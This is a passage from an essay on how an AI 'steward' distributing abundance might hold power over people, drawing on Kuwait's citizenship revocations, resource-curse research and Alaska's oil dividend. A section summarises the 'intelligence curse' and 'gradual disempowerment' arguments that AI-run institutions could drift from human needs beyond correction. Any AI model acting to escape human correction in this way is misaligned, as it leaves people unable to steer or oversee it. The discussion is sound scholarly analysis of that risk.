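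Kuwaiti citizens get free schools, universities and health care. Argaam's *Evaluating the Fiscal Impact of Public Sector Compensation in Kuwait* reports that 83.6 per cent of employed nationals work for the government, which pays 41 per cent more than private firms. The state also promises every family a house at a nominal price. CityLab (2016) described villas on plots of about 400 square metres. Kuwait Government Online's *Purchase Loans* lists loans of up to 70,000 dinars (about $227,000) for those who buy or build. The 2026/27 budget includes 964 million dinars for education support and 410 million for housing support, Times Kuwait reports. It also provides money for food, building materials and marriage grants.

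Some of the gifts have conditions. A Kuwaiti man marrying for the first time can borrow 6,000 dinars interest-free, and the Ministry of Finance repays 2,000 of them. According to Kuwait Government Online's *Social Loans (Marriage Loan)*, his wife must be Kuwaiti on the wedding day unless he has a serious disability. The loan gives men a financial reason to marry Kuwaitis, although the state doesn't forbid anyone to marry a foreigner. A richer state could offer larger incentives, so abundance gives an allocator more influence over how people live unless it gives the money without conditions.

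Most people in Kuwait get little of this. Migrant workers make up about 70 per cent of the population and 85 per cent of the labour force, a UN expert said in UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination* (2026). They do much of the work that a steward's robots would do.

### An assembly suspended and a register revised

For most of the period since 1963, Kuwait also had an elected assembly that could question ministers and force them out of office. It was the strongest parliament in the Gulf, but its quarrels with the government often left both unable to do much. In May 2024 the emir, Sheikh Meshal al-Ahmad Al-Sabah, dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. His government then moved faster. In March 2025 it passed a law, long stuck in parliament, that allowed it to borrow for the first time since 2017, and the IMF speaks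 of reform momentum.

In late 2024 the government also began to review who was a citizen. The interior ministry said the campaign was meant to correct fraudulent naturalisations based on invented family trees and false claims of residence, according to IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules*. The first large group to lose citizenship was women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage, often after giving up another nationality. AFP counted more than 37,000 people who had lost citizenship, at least 26,000 of them women, according to The New Arab's *UN rights office 'concerned' as Kuwaitis lose citizenship*.

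The total is uncertain because officials publish decrees but no running totals, and dependants of the people listed also lose their citizenship. *Visit to Kuwait* (Alsalem, 2026), a report by the UN's expert on violence against women, estimates that the decisions had affected 40,000 to 60,000 people by August 2025. The National reports almost 50,000 in 2025 alone, and another 2,192 in June 2026. Members of the UN committee cited about 70,000 in August. In October the government removed at least 415 more people, reportedly including a billionaire, according to Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026), which puts the total for recent years at more than 50,000. On any of these counts, between 3 and 5 per cent of citizens have lost their citizenship.

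What they lost depended on how they had become Kuwaiti. Arab Times' *Kuwait Cabinet Issues Circular Detailing Rights of Revoked Citizens* (2025) describes the terms for one group, which included people who had gained citizenship through a relative. They could keep working for the state on contract, but not as supervisors. They could also keep one home, finish courses they had started, and use a Kuwaiti passport for only four more months. They had to give up any state-owned farm plot or beach chalet, and those who had finished building a house with a state loan had to repay it in full within a year. All these concessions ended if they had not settled their status in the country within a year, or if a court convicted them of certain crimes, including offences against the emir.

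Kuwait's delegation told the UN committee that people who had lost their nationality could still work, study and draw pensions. Alsalem found that officials had applied such measures only sporadically. Three human rights groups say in a briefing, summarised in Statelessness Fund's *Citizenship stripping in Kuwait*, that thousands are now stateless and without health care, jobs or pensions. Each account may be true of some people, since treatment varied so much between groups of former citizens.

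Appeals offer little protection. The government set up a grievance committee, which had received more than 5,000 complaints by May 2025, but the committee sends its reports to the cabinet, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Citizens' rights continue to deteriorate as government escalates stripping of nationality*. A 2026 decree sharply limited the courts' power to review nationality decisions (ADHRB, *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns*, 2026). People who kept their citizenship were also affected. In November 2026, New Zealand suspended visa-free entry for all Kuwaiti passport holders for three months because it could no longer be sure of their status (Legit.ng, *New Zealand suspends visa-free entry for citizens of 1 country, gives reason*).

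Some of the fraud was real. The Saudi newspaper Okaz describes one case in *كويتي باع اسمه قبل 50 عاماً.. 1106 أشخاص ينتسبون لرجل واحد*. Investigators noticed that a dead man's inheritance papers left out some of his supposed sons. Two of the omitted men had become citizens in the early 1970s, at the ages of 40 and 60, and DNA tests showed that their children were not related to their official uncles. The government has withdrawn citizenship from 896 people in that family file.

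Kuwait has also used its power to revoke citizenship against critics. A decree of July 2026 removed the citizenship of six people, five of them activists in exile, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* (2026). Most of the others who lost their citizenship were not dissidents, unlike the people on Venezuela's Maisanta list. But officials said the review would leave "no one exempt", and nobody has measured how many people now keep their opinions to themselves.

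### Small cuts and total ones

Kuwait's citizens are well off, but those who lost their citizenship were badly hurt. A simple formula shows why abundance protects people from some losses but not others. Suppose a person who consumes *c* has utility −1/*c*, where *c* = 1 is bare survival. Each extra unit is then worth less to her than the last, as most economists assume.

Taking a tenth from someone who consumes 100 lowers her utility from −0.01 to about −0.0111. Taking a tenth from someone who consumes 10,000 lowers it from −0.0001 to about −0.000111, a loss a hundred times smaller. The argument from abundance is therefore right that a steward would hardly inconvenience a rich critic by docking a tenth of her allowance.

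Cutting her off entirely is a different matter, because she falls to 1 from wherever she started.

| | Normally consumes 100 | Normally consumes 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility lost through a 10% cut | 0.0011 | 0.000011 |
| Utility lost by falling to 1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| Share of consumption she would give up to avoid a 1% risk of falling to 1 | 50% | 99% |
| Utility lost by falling to a guaranteed 100 | 0 | 0.0099 |

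The third row comes from comparing a certain amount with the gamble. A 99 per cent chance of 10,000 and a 1 per cent chance of 1 give an average utility of −0.0101, the same as 99 for certain. By this formula, the rich woman would give up almost everything to avoid a small risk of exclusion, so she would probably keep quiet if that removed the risk.

These results depend on the formula. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, the other common choice, a 10 per cent cut hurts rich and poor equally, and being cut off hurts the rich person twice as much as the poor one. In 2008, Richard Layard and colleagues estimated from happiness surveys that the true relationship lies between the two formulas, nearer the logarithm. On their estimate, a 10 per cent cut would hurt the richer person about a third as much as the poorer one, so threats of small cuts would weaken with wealth but not vanish.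 Wealth does not make exclusion easier to bear under any of these assumptions.

The last row suggests a remedy. If the person who normally consumes 10,000 could always fall back on 100, being cut off would do her about a hundredth as much harm as falling to 1. A rich economy could therefore remove about 99 per cent of the harm by guaranteeing an outside option worth only 1 per cent of normal consumption, provided the steward could not withdraw it.

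### What plenty cannot produce

The formula treats consumption as a single quantity that machines can increase, but they can't increase the supply of some things people want. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), and argued that economic growth makes people compete harder for them. If a lake has room for 100 houses and 10,000 families want one, making every family ten times richer would raise the price at auction tenfold, and the same 100 families would get the houses.

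Kuwait's housing queue only partly illustrates this. More than 100,000 people were waiting in 2016, although the country could easily afford the villas and had enough land. At 400 square metres each, 100,000 plots cover about 40 square kilometres, or 0.2 per cent of Kuwait. The government was slow to build roads, pipes and power lines into the desert, and few people want to live far from the capital. A competent steward would clear most of the queue but would still have to decide who got the homes by the sea.

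Status is scarce in a similar way, since half of any group must be in its lower half. But people can belong to many groups, and the worst singer in a choir may be the best gardener on their street. A steward that let many kinds of clubs and communities flourish would therefore give more people something to be proud of. Most people would have little to be proud of if the steward published a single ranking or gave the best houses to those it judged most deserving.

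Attention is limited by the hours in a day. If everyone spends two hours a day listening to other people, the average person is listened to for two hours, however rich people are. A broadcaster with a million listeners takes up much of that time. AI companions might make up some of the difference for lonely people, but they would be less useful to someone who wants to persuade her neighbours of something. A steward that ran the channels would decide whom the neighbours heard.

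Political power, too, can be divided but not expanded. On a council of nine, each member has a ninth of the votes, and no amount of wealth can give all nine a majority. When the climbers, the families and the sect disagree about the valley, abundance can provide a second valley but can't reproduce the one with the graves in it, so somebody has to decide and the others have to live with the decision.

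Unlike the other items on this list, membership can be created by an authority in any quantity. It is scarce only when existing members, or whoever acts for them, keep it so. Kuwait's citizens have a financial reason to do this. If the sovereign fund were divided among all 5.1 million residents instead of citizens alone, each share would be worth under $200,000 rather than $670,000. In July 2026 Kuwait abolished naturalisation through residence altogether, ADHRB reports. A steward that could produce almost anything at almost no cost would have much less reason to turn people away. But existing members might still object that newcomers would outvote them or change the language spoken in public, and a steward that served those members would have to take the objection seriously.

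### Oil money and political silence

Political scientists often say that rulers of rich states buy their people's obedience, and Kuwait's history gives this claim some support. Before oil, its rulers taxed pearl merchants. Around 1910 several of the richest merchants sailed to Bahrain in protest at a new tax, and the ruler dropped it to get them back. In 1938 merchants organised an elected council, which the ruler dissolved within months. Jill Crystal argues in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) that once oil revenue went straight to the ruler, the merchants gave up their claim to a say in government in return for a share of the money.

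Olofsgård, Desai and Yousef (2009), in *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains*, looked for such exchanges more widely. In their model, a ruler without a democratic mandate can keep people loyal with money or with some influence over policy, and can offer more of one to make up for less of the other. Data on welfare spending and political rights in 80 non-democratic states from 1975 to 1999 were generally consistent with this trade-off. The bargain tended to break down in military and highly repressive dictatorships, where rulers presumably relied on force instead.

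Giving citizens money does not always prevent protest, however. In January 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars. Officials tied the gift to national anniversaries. The National's *Kuwaitis happy with emir's 1,000 dinar gift* quotes a man whose friend planned to spend his family's 8,000 dinars on a Chevrolet. That November, demonstrators angry about corruption forced their way into parliament, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards.

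Many researchers have studied whether oil itself keeps countries undemocratic. Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their governments could tax less, spend more on favours and pay for more soldiers. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011 with data on 168 countries, some of it going back to 1800. They followed each country over time instead of comparing one country with another, and found no general tendency for oil to make countries more authoritarian. Some dictatorships with oil would probably have been dictatorships without it.

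Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that looking at long periods as a whole obscures a change in the 1970s, when governments took over oil fields that foreign companies had run. Before then, most of the profit never reached the rulers. Afterwards, oil did seem to make democracy less likely. If they are right, the harm to democracy depends less on a country's wealth than on whether its rulers receive the money directly, as a steward would.

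Oil also seems to affect press freedom. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2009 that a dictator may tolerate a fairly free press because it tells him which officials are failing. A ruler with enough oil can manage without that information because he doesn't depend on a productive economy. They found that the media were less free in countries with more oil, especially under dictators. Kuwait was a partial exception, since for decades its press was among the freest in the Gulf.

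### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the oil argument to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They reason that governments and companies invest in people's education and health, and put up with their demands, partly because they need productive workers and taxpayers. If AI does the work, a state can live on AI as Kuwait lives on oil, and it gains much less from spending on people. They don't think this is inevitable. They want to prevent AI disasters without concentrating control of AI, spread AI tools that keep people economically useful, and strengthen democratic institutions before that happens.

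The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho makes a similar argument against the hope of a universal high income in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He writes that owners of capital and their workers have needed each other throughout history, but that human-level AI and capable robots would end that dependence, leaving elites with no incentive to support a universal basic income, let alone a high one. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic scenario, and accepts that AI may instead bring abundance and great freedom.

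Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), make an argument that depends less on anyone being selfish. They say economies, governments and cultures serve people because people deliberately steer them by voting, buying and complaining, and because these institutions can't run without people, who notice when something hurts them and stop co-operating. If AI gradually takes over the work, the buying decisions and the production of news and films, each institution can drift away from what people need without anyone intending it. Drift in one also weakens the others. For example, people who have lost their income find it harder to influence politics. Even without an AI rebellion, people may eventually be unable to correct the course.

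### How far oil resembles a benevolent steward

Most of the intelligence curse disappears if the steward is benevolent, because Drago, Laine and Carvalho describe rulers who look after people only when doing so benefits the rulers. Their argument still applies to the people who choose the steward's aims or could change them later. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is less affected by assuming benevolence, because a steward with slightly wrong aims could drift too, and it would not need people, whose refusal to cooperate might otherwise reveal the mistake.

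This problem would probably be worse under an AI steward than it has been in Kuwait. Kuwait's rulers have never needed much of their citizens' labour, but they have sometimes needed their support. When Iraq invaded in August 1990, the emir fled to Saudi Arabia. That October he met opposition leaders in Jeddah, who backed his return, and the government promised to restore the parliament he had suspended in 1986. Kuwaitis elected a new one in 1992. Citizens also staff the ministries and the police, so a ruler who lost their loyalty altogether would struggle to govern. A steward that ran on machines would never have to bargain for its citizens' support.

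Norway is evidence for the other side. It had a settled democracy, independent courts and a professional civil service when it found oil in 1969, and it has kept them while building an enormous savings fund. Voters can dismiss the ministers responsible for the fund. Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their example can't show that such institutions would survive if nobody needed their labour. It does suggest that institutions are more likely to survive if they are built before the money arrives.

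A more competent steward would also make fewer errors in checking family records than Kuwait's interior ministry, and it would not revoke anyone's citizenship for criticism. It would still have to decide whether a woman born in Kuwait should lose her citizenship because her grandfather bought a false name in the 1970s, a question that a DNA test cannot settle.

Benevolence doesn't settle who counts as a member either. A steward that aims at the good of the people it serves could give 1.5 million people everything, treat three million others as hired help, and still be doing what its makers asked. Making it responsible for everyone alive would remove that danger, but people would still disagree about newer cases such as digital beings, whose rights MacAskill and Moorhouse count among the questions that societies will have to answer.

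Societies can take part of this decision away from whoever allocates resources. Germany's constitution forbids the state from depriving people of their citizenship, because the Nazis did this to Jews and political opponents. The state can still cancel a naturalisation that someone obtained by deliberate deception, but only within ten years. If Kuwait had applied a similar limit, most of the 896 people in the family file would probably still be citizens.

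## Alaska's dividend and the freedom an allocator can give

Kuwait gives its citizens a great deal, but it attaches conditions and can take back what it gives. Alaska, which also has oil, has paid every qualifying resident an equal sum each year since 1982 and doesn't ask how they spend it. A steward could do this on a much larger scale. Its defenders could then answer the complaint about freedom by arguing that people without money are already unfree, and that a steward that gave everyone plenty would free more people than any market has.

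### Money as a ticket

The philosopher G. A. Cohen made the underlying argument in his essay *Freedom and Money*, a reply to liberals such as Isaiah Berlin, who held that a poor person may lack the means to use his freedom without lacking the freedom itself. Cohen described a healthy woman who cannot afford to visit her sister in Bristol. The train has room for her, but if she boards without a ticket, the conductor will make her get off, and the police will help him if she resists. Poverty therefore exposes her to interference by other people, which is what defenders of negative liberty say they oppose. An illness that kept her at home would be different, because nobody would be stopping her.

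Cohen then imagined a society without money, in which the state gives each person tickets listing what she may do without interference. One ticket lets her take the train, and another lets her walk out of a shop with a coat. A person with fewer tickets would clearly have less freedom. Cohen thought money was the same kind of ticket, except that it can be used for almost anything on sale. If he is right, a steward that handed out money would give people negative liberty as well as comfort.

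Libertarians reply that being provided for is not the same as being free. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek distinguished liberty from wealth and power. He wrote that a courtier who lives in luxury but must obey his prince's every wish may be less free than a poor peasant who runs his own life. Nozick argued that people who limit someone's options do not force him to do anything as long as they act within their rights. On this view, the conductor takes nothing the woman was entitled to, because the railway owns the train.

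Cohen answered that by this reasoning a justly convicted murderer keeps his freedom in prison, since his jailers have the right to hold him. But he does lose it, as the court intended. The railway may likewise be right to charge for seats, but the charge still limits what the woman is free to do. Cohen thought all property works this way. The law that leaves a man free to pitch a tent on his own lawn stops everybody else from pitching one there. A market is therefore one way of sharing out freedom, and its defenders have to show that it is a good one.

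This seems a sound reply to Nozick, but it doesn't address the position of Hayek's courtier, who has all the tickets he could want but still depends on the prince who issues them. In a market, people get their money from many employers, customers and relatives, while the steward would provide everyone's money and could stop. Cohen's argument makes that power look more serious, because a steward that withheld money would be taking away freedom.

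### The freedom to refuse

In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argued that a society is free if it enforces people's rights securely, if each person owns herself, and if each has the greatest possible opportunity to do whatever she might want, with priority for those who have the least opportunity. He wrote "might want" because otherwise people could become freer by learning to want only what they already had. Since he thought money gives people freedom, he concluded that governments should pay everyone the highest income the economy can sustain, without asking whether they work, what they earn or whom they live with.

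Critics objected that a healthy man who surfed all day would be living off other people's work. This objection mostly disappears in an automated economy, because nobody would have to work to feed him. He would still use land and energy that others might want, so people could still argue about the size of his share.

Sen's idea of substantive freedom goes beyond money. He compared someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both eat very little, but only the first could choose to eat. The same payment gives people different amounts of freedom. It buys much less in an Alaskan village that gets its food by plane than it does in Anchorage, and a resident who needs a carer may spend all of it on basics. Correcting for these differences would bring back the case-by-case judgments that equal payments are meant to avoid. Sen also counts the freedom to vote and to criticise a government as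 part of what development is for, so his theory supports the steward's spending but not its rule.

The defenders' case is strongest where markets leave people at the mercy of particular individuals. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes employers who search workers' bags in unpaid time, restrict their toilet breaks, or dismiss them for what they say at weekends. In much of the United States, a landlord can refuse to renew a lease without giving a reason. Someone with no income of her own may stay with a violent partner because she cannot pay rent anywhere else. A 2018 review by Ana Maria Buller and colleagues found that most of the cash transfer programmes they examined in poorer countries reduced violence between partners.

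An unconditional income would let the worker resign and the tenant or the partner move out. Friedman's point that a worker can go to another employer is little help to someone who cannot miss a month's wages while she looks for one. With the income she would still depend on the steward, but many people would be in a much better position than they are now.

### The same cheque for everyone

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest this money but may not spend it without another amendment. The legislature wrote a formula for the fund's income, which the Alaska Supreme Court set out in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The state adds up the income of the last five years and takes 21 per cent of the total, about one average year's income. It pays out half of that amount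 as dividends, in equal shares. If the fund earned $5 billion in each of five years, the formula would set aside $2.625 billion for dividends, or $4,200 for each of 625,000 people.

Alaska's first dividend plan, passed in 1980, gave every adult $50 for each year of residence since statehood in 1959, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and the legislature then voted to pay the same amount to everyone who had lived in the state for at least six months. The dividend became equal partly because of a court that the state government did not control.

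The first dividend, paid in 1982, was $1,000. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* shows a low of $331 in 1984 and payments above $1,000 in most years since 1996. Someone who received every dividend from 1982 to 2024 got $52,831 in total. Children qualify too, so a family of four received $8,288 in 2015. In 2026 dollars, the payments have ranged from about $1,040 in 1984 to about $3,800 in 2022, according to *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026).

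Alaska pays each adult separately, whether or not they are married or working, and does not judge whether they deserve it. But it has excluded people convicted of felonies since 1989, and it later excluded some repeat offenders convicted of lesser crimes. People can sign away future dividends only to government agencies, although private creditors with a court judgment can take most of a payment.

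### Work and a sense of control

A steward would not need people to work, but how Alaskans responded to the dividend is a clue to how people use an unconditional income. No group of Alaskans went without the dividend, so *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska with a mix of six other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington, weighted to resemble Alaska before 1982. Until 2014, the average share of adults with jobs differed by only 0.1 percentage points, though the true effect could lie anywhere between a fall of 3 points and a rise of 3.3. Part-time work rose by 1.8 points, or 17 per cent, and most of the increase seems to have been among married women.

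Jones and Marinescu repeated the exercise 1,836 times for other states and years in which no dividend began, and 94 per cent of these tests produced a larger employment difference than Alaska's. The part-time result is less secure, because it shrank when they used the same mixture of states for both outcomes and nearly disappeared when they compared Alaska with Washington alone. Pala (2025), in *Control VAR*, used changes in the dividend's size over more than thirty payments and also found no fall in employment. In a simpler analysis of Alaska alone, large dividends were followed by lower employment, but Pala found the same pattern in states that never paid one. The biggest payments had come after stock market booms and before recessions.

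Jones and Marinescu suggest that the dividend may have made people want to work slightly less, but that spending it created enough jobs to offset this. They also accept that a payment of about $3,900 per household may be too small to change many people's decisions. That is a serious limitation by Van Parijs's standard, because his concept of real freedom includes the ability to refuse a job. In a 2017 survey cited by Jones and Marinescu, 40 per cent of Alaskans said the dividend had made quite a bit or a great deal of difference to their lives, and 20 per cent said it had made none.

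Finland tested what happens when a state removes the conditions on a payment without making it much larger. In 2017 and 2018 its social insurance agency, Kela, paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, about as much as basic unemployment benefit after tax. They did not have to look for work, and they kept the money if they found a job. In the first year they worked no more than the comparison group. In the second they worked about 78 days, six more than the comparison group. But the government had by then changed the rules for ordinary claimants, so the trial cannot show how much of the difference came from the basic income.

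In a telephone survey near the end of the experiment, the Finnish recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the comparison group. They were also more confident about their future and their ability to influence society. This fits the idea that people feel more in control when no official can stop their money. But fewer than a third of the recipients and only about a fifth of the comparison group answered, so respondents in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

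Larger payments do not clearly do more. In a trial in Texas and Illinois, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. Those who got the larger sum were 2 percentage points less likely to work, and worked a little over an hour less a week. They did not move into better jobs, as they might have done if the money had given them more bargaining power with employers, and their drop in stress faded after the first year. But they knew the money would stop, and few people would give up a steady job for an income that lasts three years. Alaska's dividend is permanent but small, so neither it nor the trial shows what people would do with a generous income they could rely on for life.

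### The veto of 2016

When oil prices fell in the mid-2010s, Alaska's budget went deep into deficit. In May 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for that year's dividends, as the formula required. In June Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut this to $695.65 million. An override needed the votes of three-quarters of the legislators, who met in July but did not vote on it. Each resident received $1,022, about half of what they had expected.

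One current and two former legislators sued. The 1976 amendment sends the fund's income to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", and they argued that the dividend formula was such a law, so the state had to pay the dividend automatically. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. The constitution forbids reserving state revenue for a particular purpose, because its drafters wanted legislators to weigh every use of public money each year. The court held that the amendment exempted only money going into the fund, not income coming out. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

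In *Did the Alaska Supreme Court Get it Right*, McGee (2020) argues that the court gave the word "provided" a meaning that ordinary voters would not have given it. He had represented three residents who supported the lawsuit. He describes the old dividend as automatic, paid without any need for legislators to approve the money. The court noted that legislators had nevertheless approved it every year since 1982, apparently in case the constitution required it. For 34 years, recipients could not have told from the payments whether the dividend was a right or a yearly gift from politicians. Their situation resembles Pettit's example of the kindly master.

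Walker did not cut the dividend for his own benefit. He told the Associated Press (2017) that it was by far his hardest decision as governor, and that he had made it so that there would be dividends in the future. He may have been right. But a benevolent steward could reason the same way, perhaps with better forecasts. The cut depended on one person having the power to reduce everyone's payment, whatever his motives.

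According to the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017), the ruling also covered the legislature, which had reduced the 2017 dividend itself. Since then the amount has depended on each year's budget.

| Year | Payment per person |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2017 | $1,100 |
| 2018 | $1,600 |
| 2019 | $1,606 |
| 2020 | $992 |
| 2021 | $1,114 |
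| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,200 |

Some of these sums include extra payments for energy costs. In 2024, instead of using the formula or a fixed sum, legislators kept three-quarters of the year's transfer from the fund for public services and divided the rest among residents, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). They added $298 per resident from surplus oil revenue. For 2025 Governor Mike Dunleavy, who had won office in 2018 promising full dividends, proposed about $3,900. This would have used up more than half of the state's main rainy-day fund, and legislators chose $1,000, the smallest payment ever after inflation, according to Stone's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The 2026 payment is $1,000 plus $200 for energy. The state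 had the extra money because the Iran war pushed oil prices far above forecasts, Sabbatini reported in the Juneau Independent.

Alaska's politicians have changed the dividend, which rested on an ordinary law, but they have left alone the savings, which the constitution bars them from spending without voters' approval. By September 2025 the fund held more than $86 billion.

### Three ways to provide for a critic

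Suppose a woman in Fairbanks campaigns to abolish the steward. If the steward, or whoever had gained control of it, wanted to punish her, her alternatives would depend on how the steward provides for people.

| Design | Cutting off one critic | Cutting everyone's share | What the critic can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steward decides case by case | It refuses her next request | It makes new decisions | Nothing |
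| An ordinary law sets an equal payment | It needs an eligibility rule that excludes her | In Alaska, one veto or a majority of legislators is enough | The same as her neighbours, whatever that is this year |
| Each person owns property outright | It has to take her property openly | It has to change the constitution or defy the courts | The income from her own share |

The equal payment protects a critic better than Alaska's cuts suggest. Governor Walker could not have halved his opponents' dividends without halving his supporters' as well, so anyone who tried to use the dividend against a critic would anger everybody. The weak point is the rule about who qualifies. Alaska excludes felons, and a government that made some kinds of protest a felony could stop paying protesters under a law that applied equally to all. Kuwait's government did something similar when it decided who was a citizen.

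Outright ownership would remove the yearly decision. The fund's $86 billion came to about $140,000 for each person who received a dividend. At an annual return of 5 per cent, each would receive about $7,000 a year, seven times the 2025 payment. But most of the money the state now draws from the fund pays for public services. If residents owned the fund, the state would have to tax them to run its schools. Alaska repealed its income tax in 1980, and Alaskans might not welcome it back. But the tax would restore some of their influence over the state, because the state would need their money, as Kuwait's rulers needed the pearl merchants' money before oil.

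Alaska has tried something close to this design. In 1971 the US Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by giving about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new Native-owned corporations. Each person who enrolled received shares that, with a few exceptions, they could not sell. These corporations pay their own dividends, which the governor cannot veto. But shareholders still depend on the discretion of the boards they elect, which decide how much to pay. The settlement also shows the limits of ownership, since the same law ended Native claims to the rest of the state, including hunting and fishing rights.

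Even if everyone owned a secure share, the steward would control whatever the shares did not produce. The woman in Fairbanks might get $7,000 a year that nobody could stop, but she would buy her medicines and heating from the steward. If it doubled its prices, her income would buy half as much. If it issued the currency, it could also reduce what her income buys by creating more money. It would run the power grid and the roads, keep the register of what she owned, and decide what happened to unowned land. Shares in farms and solar plants, like those that could stand in for the freedom to leave, would protect her better than an income, provided that their owners could trade without going through the steward.

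Children would be another difficulty. The 1971 settlement gave shares only to Natives alive on the day it became law. People born later had to inherit shares or wait for the corporations to vote to include them, as several have since done. If a society handed out all its property at once, the next generation would depend on its parents, and some parents would have nothing left to give. The alternative is to hold back part of the wealth for people not yet born, but then somebody has to manage it and decide when to pay it out.
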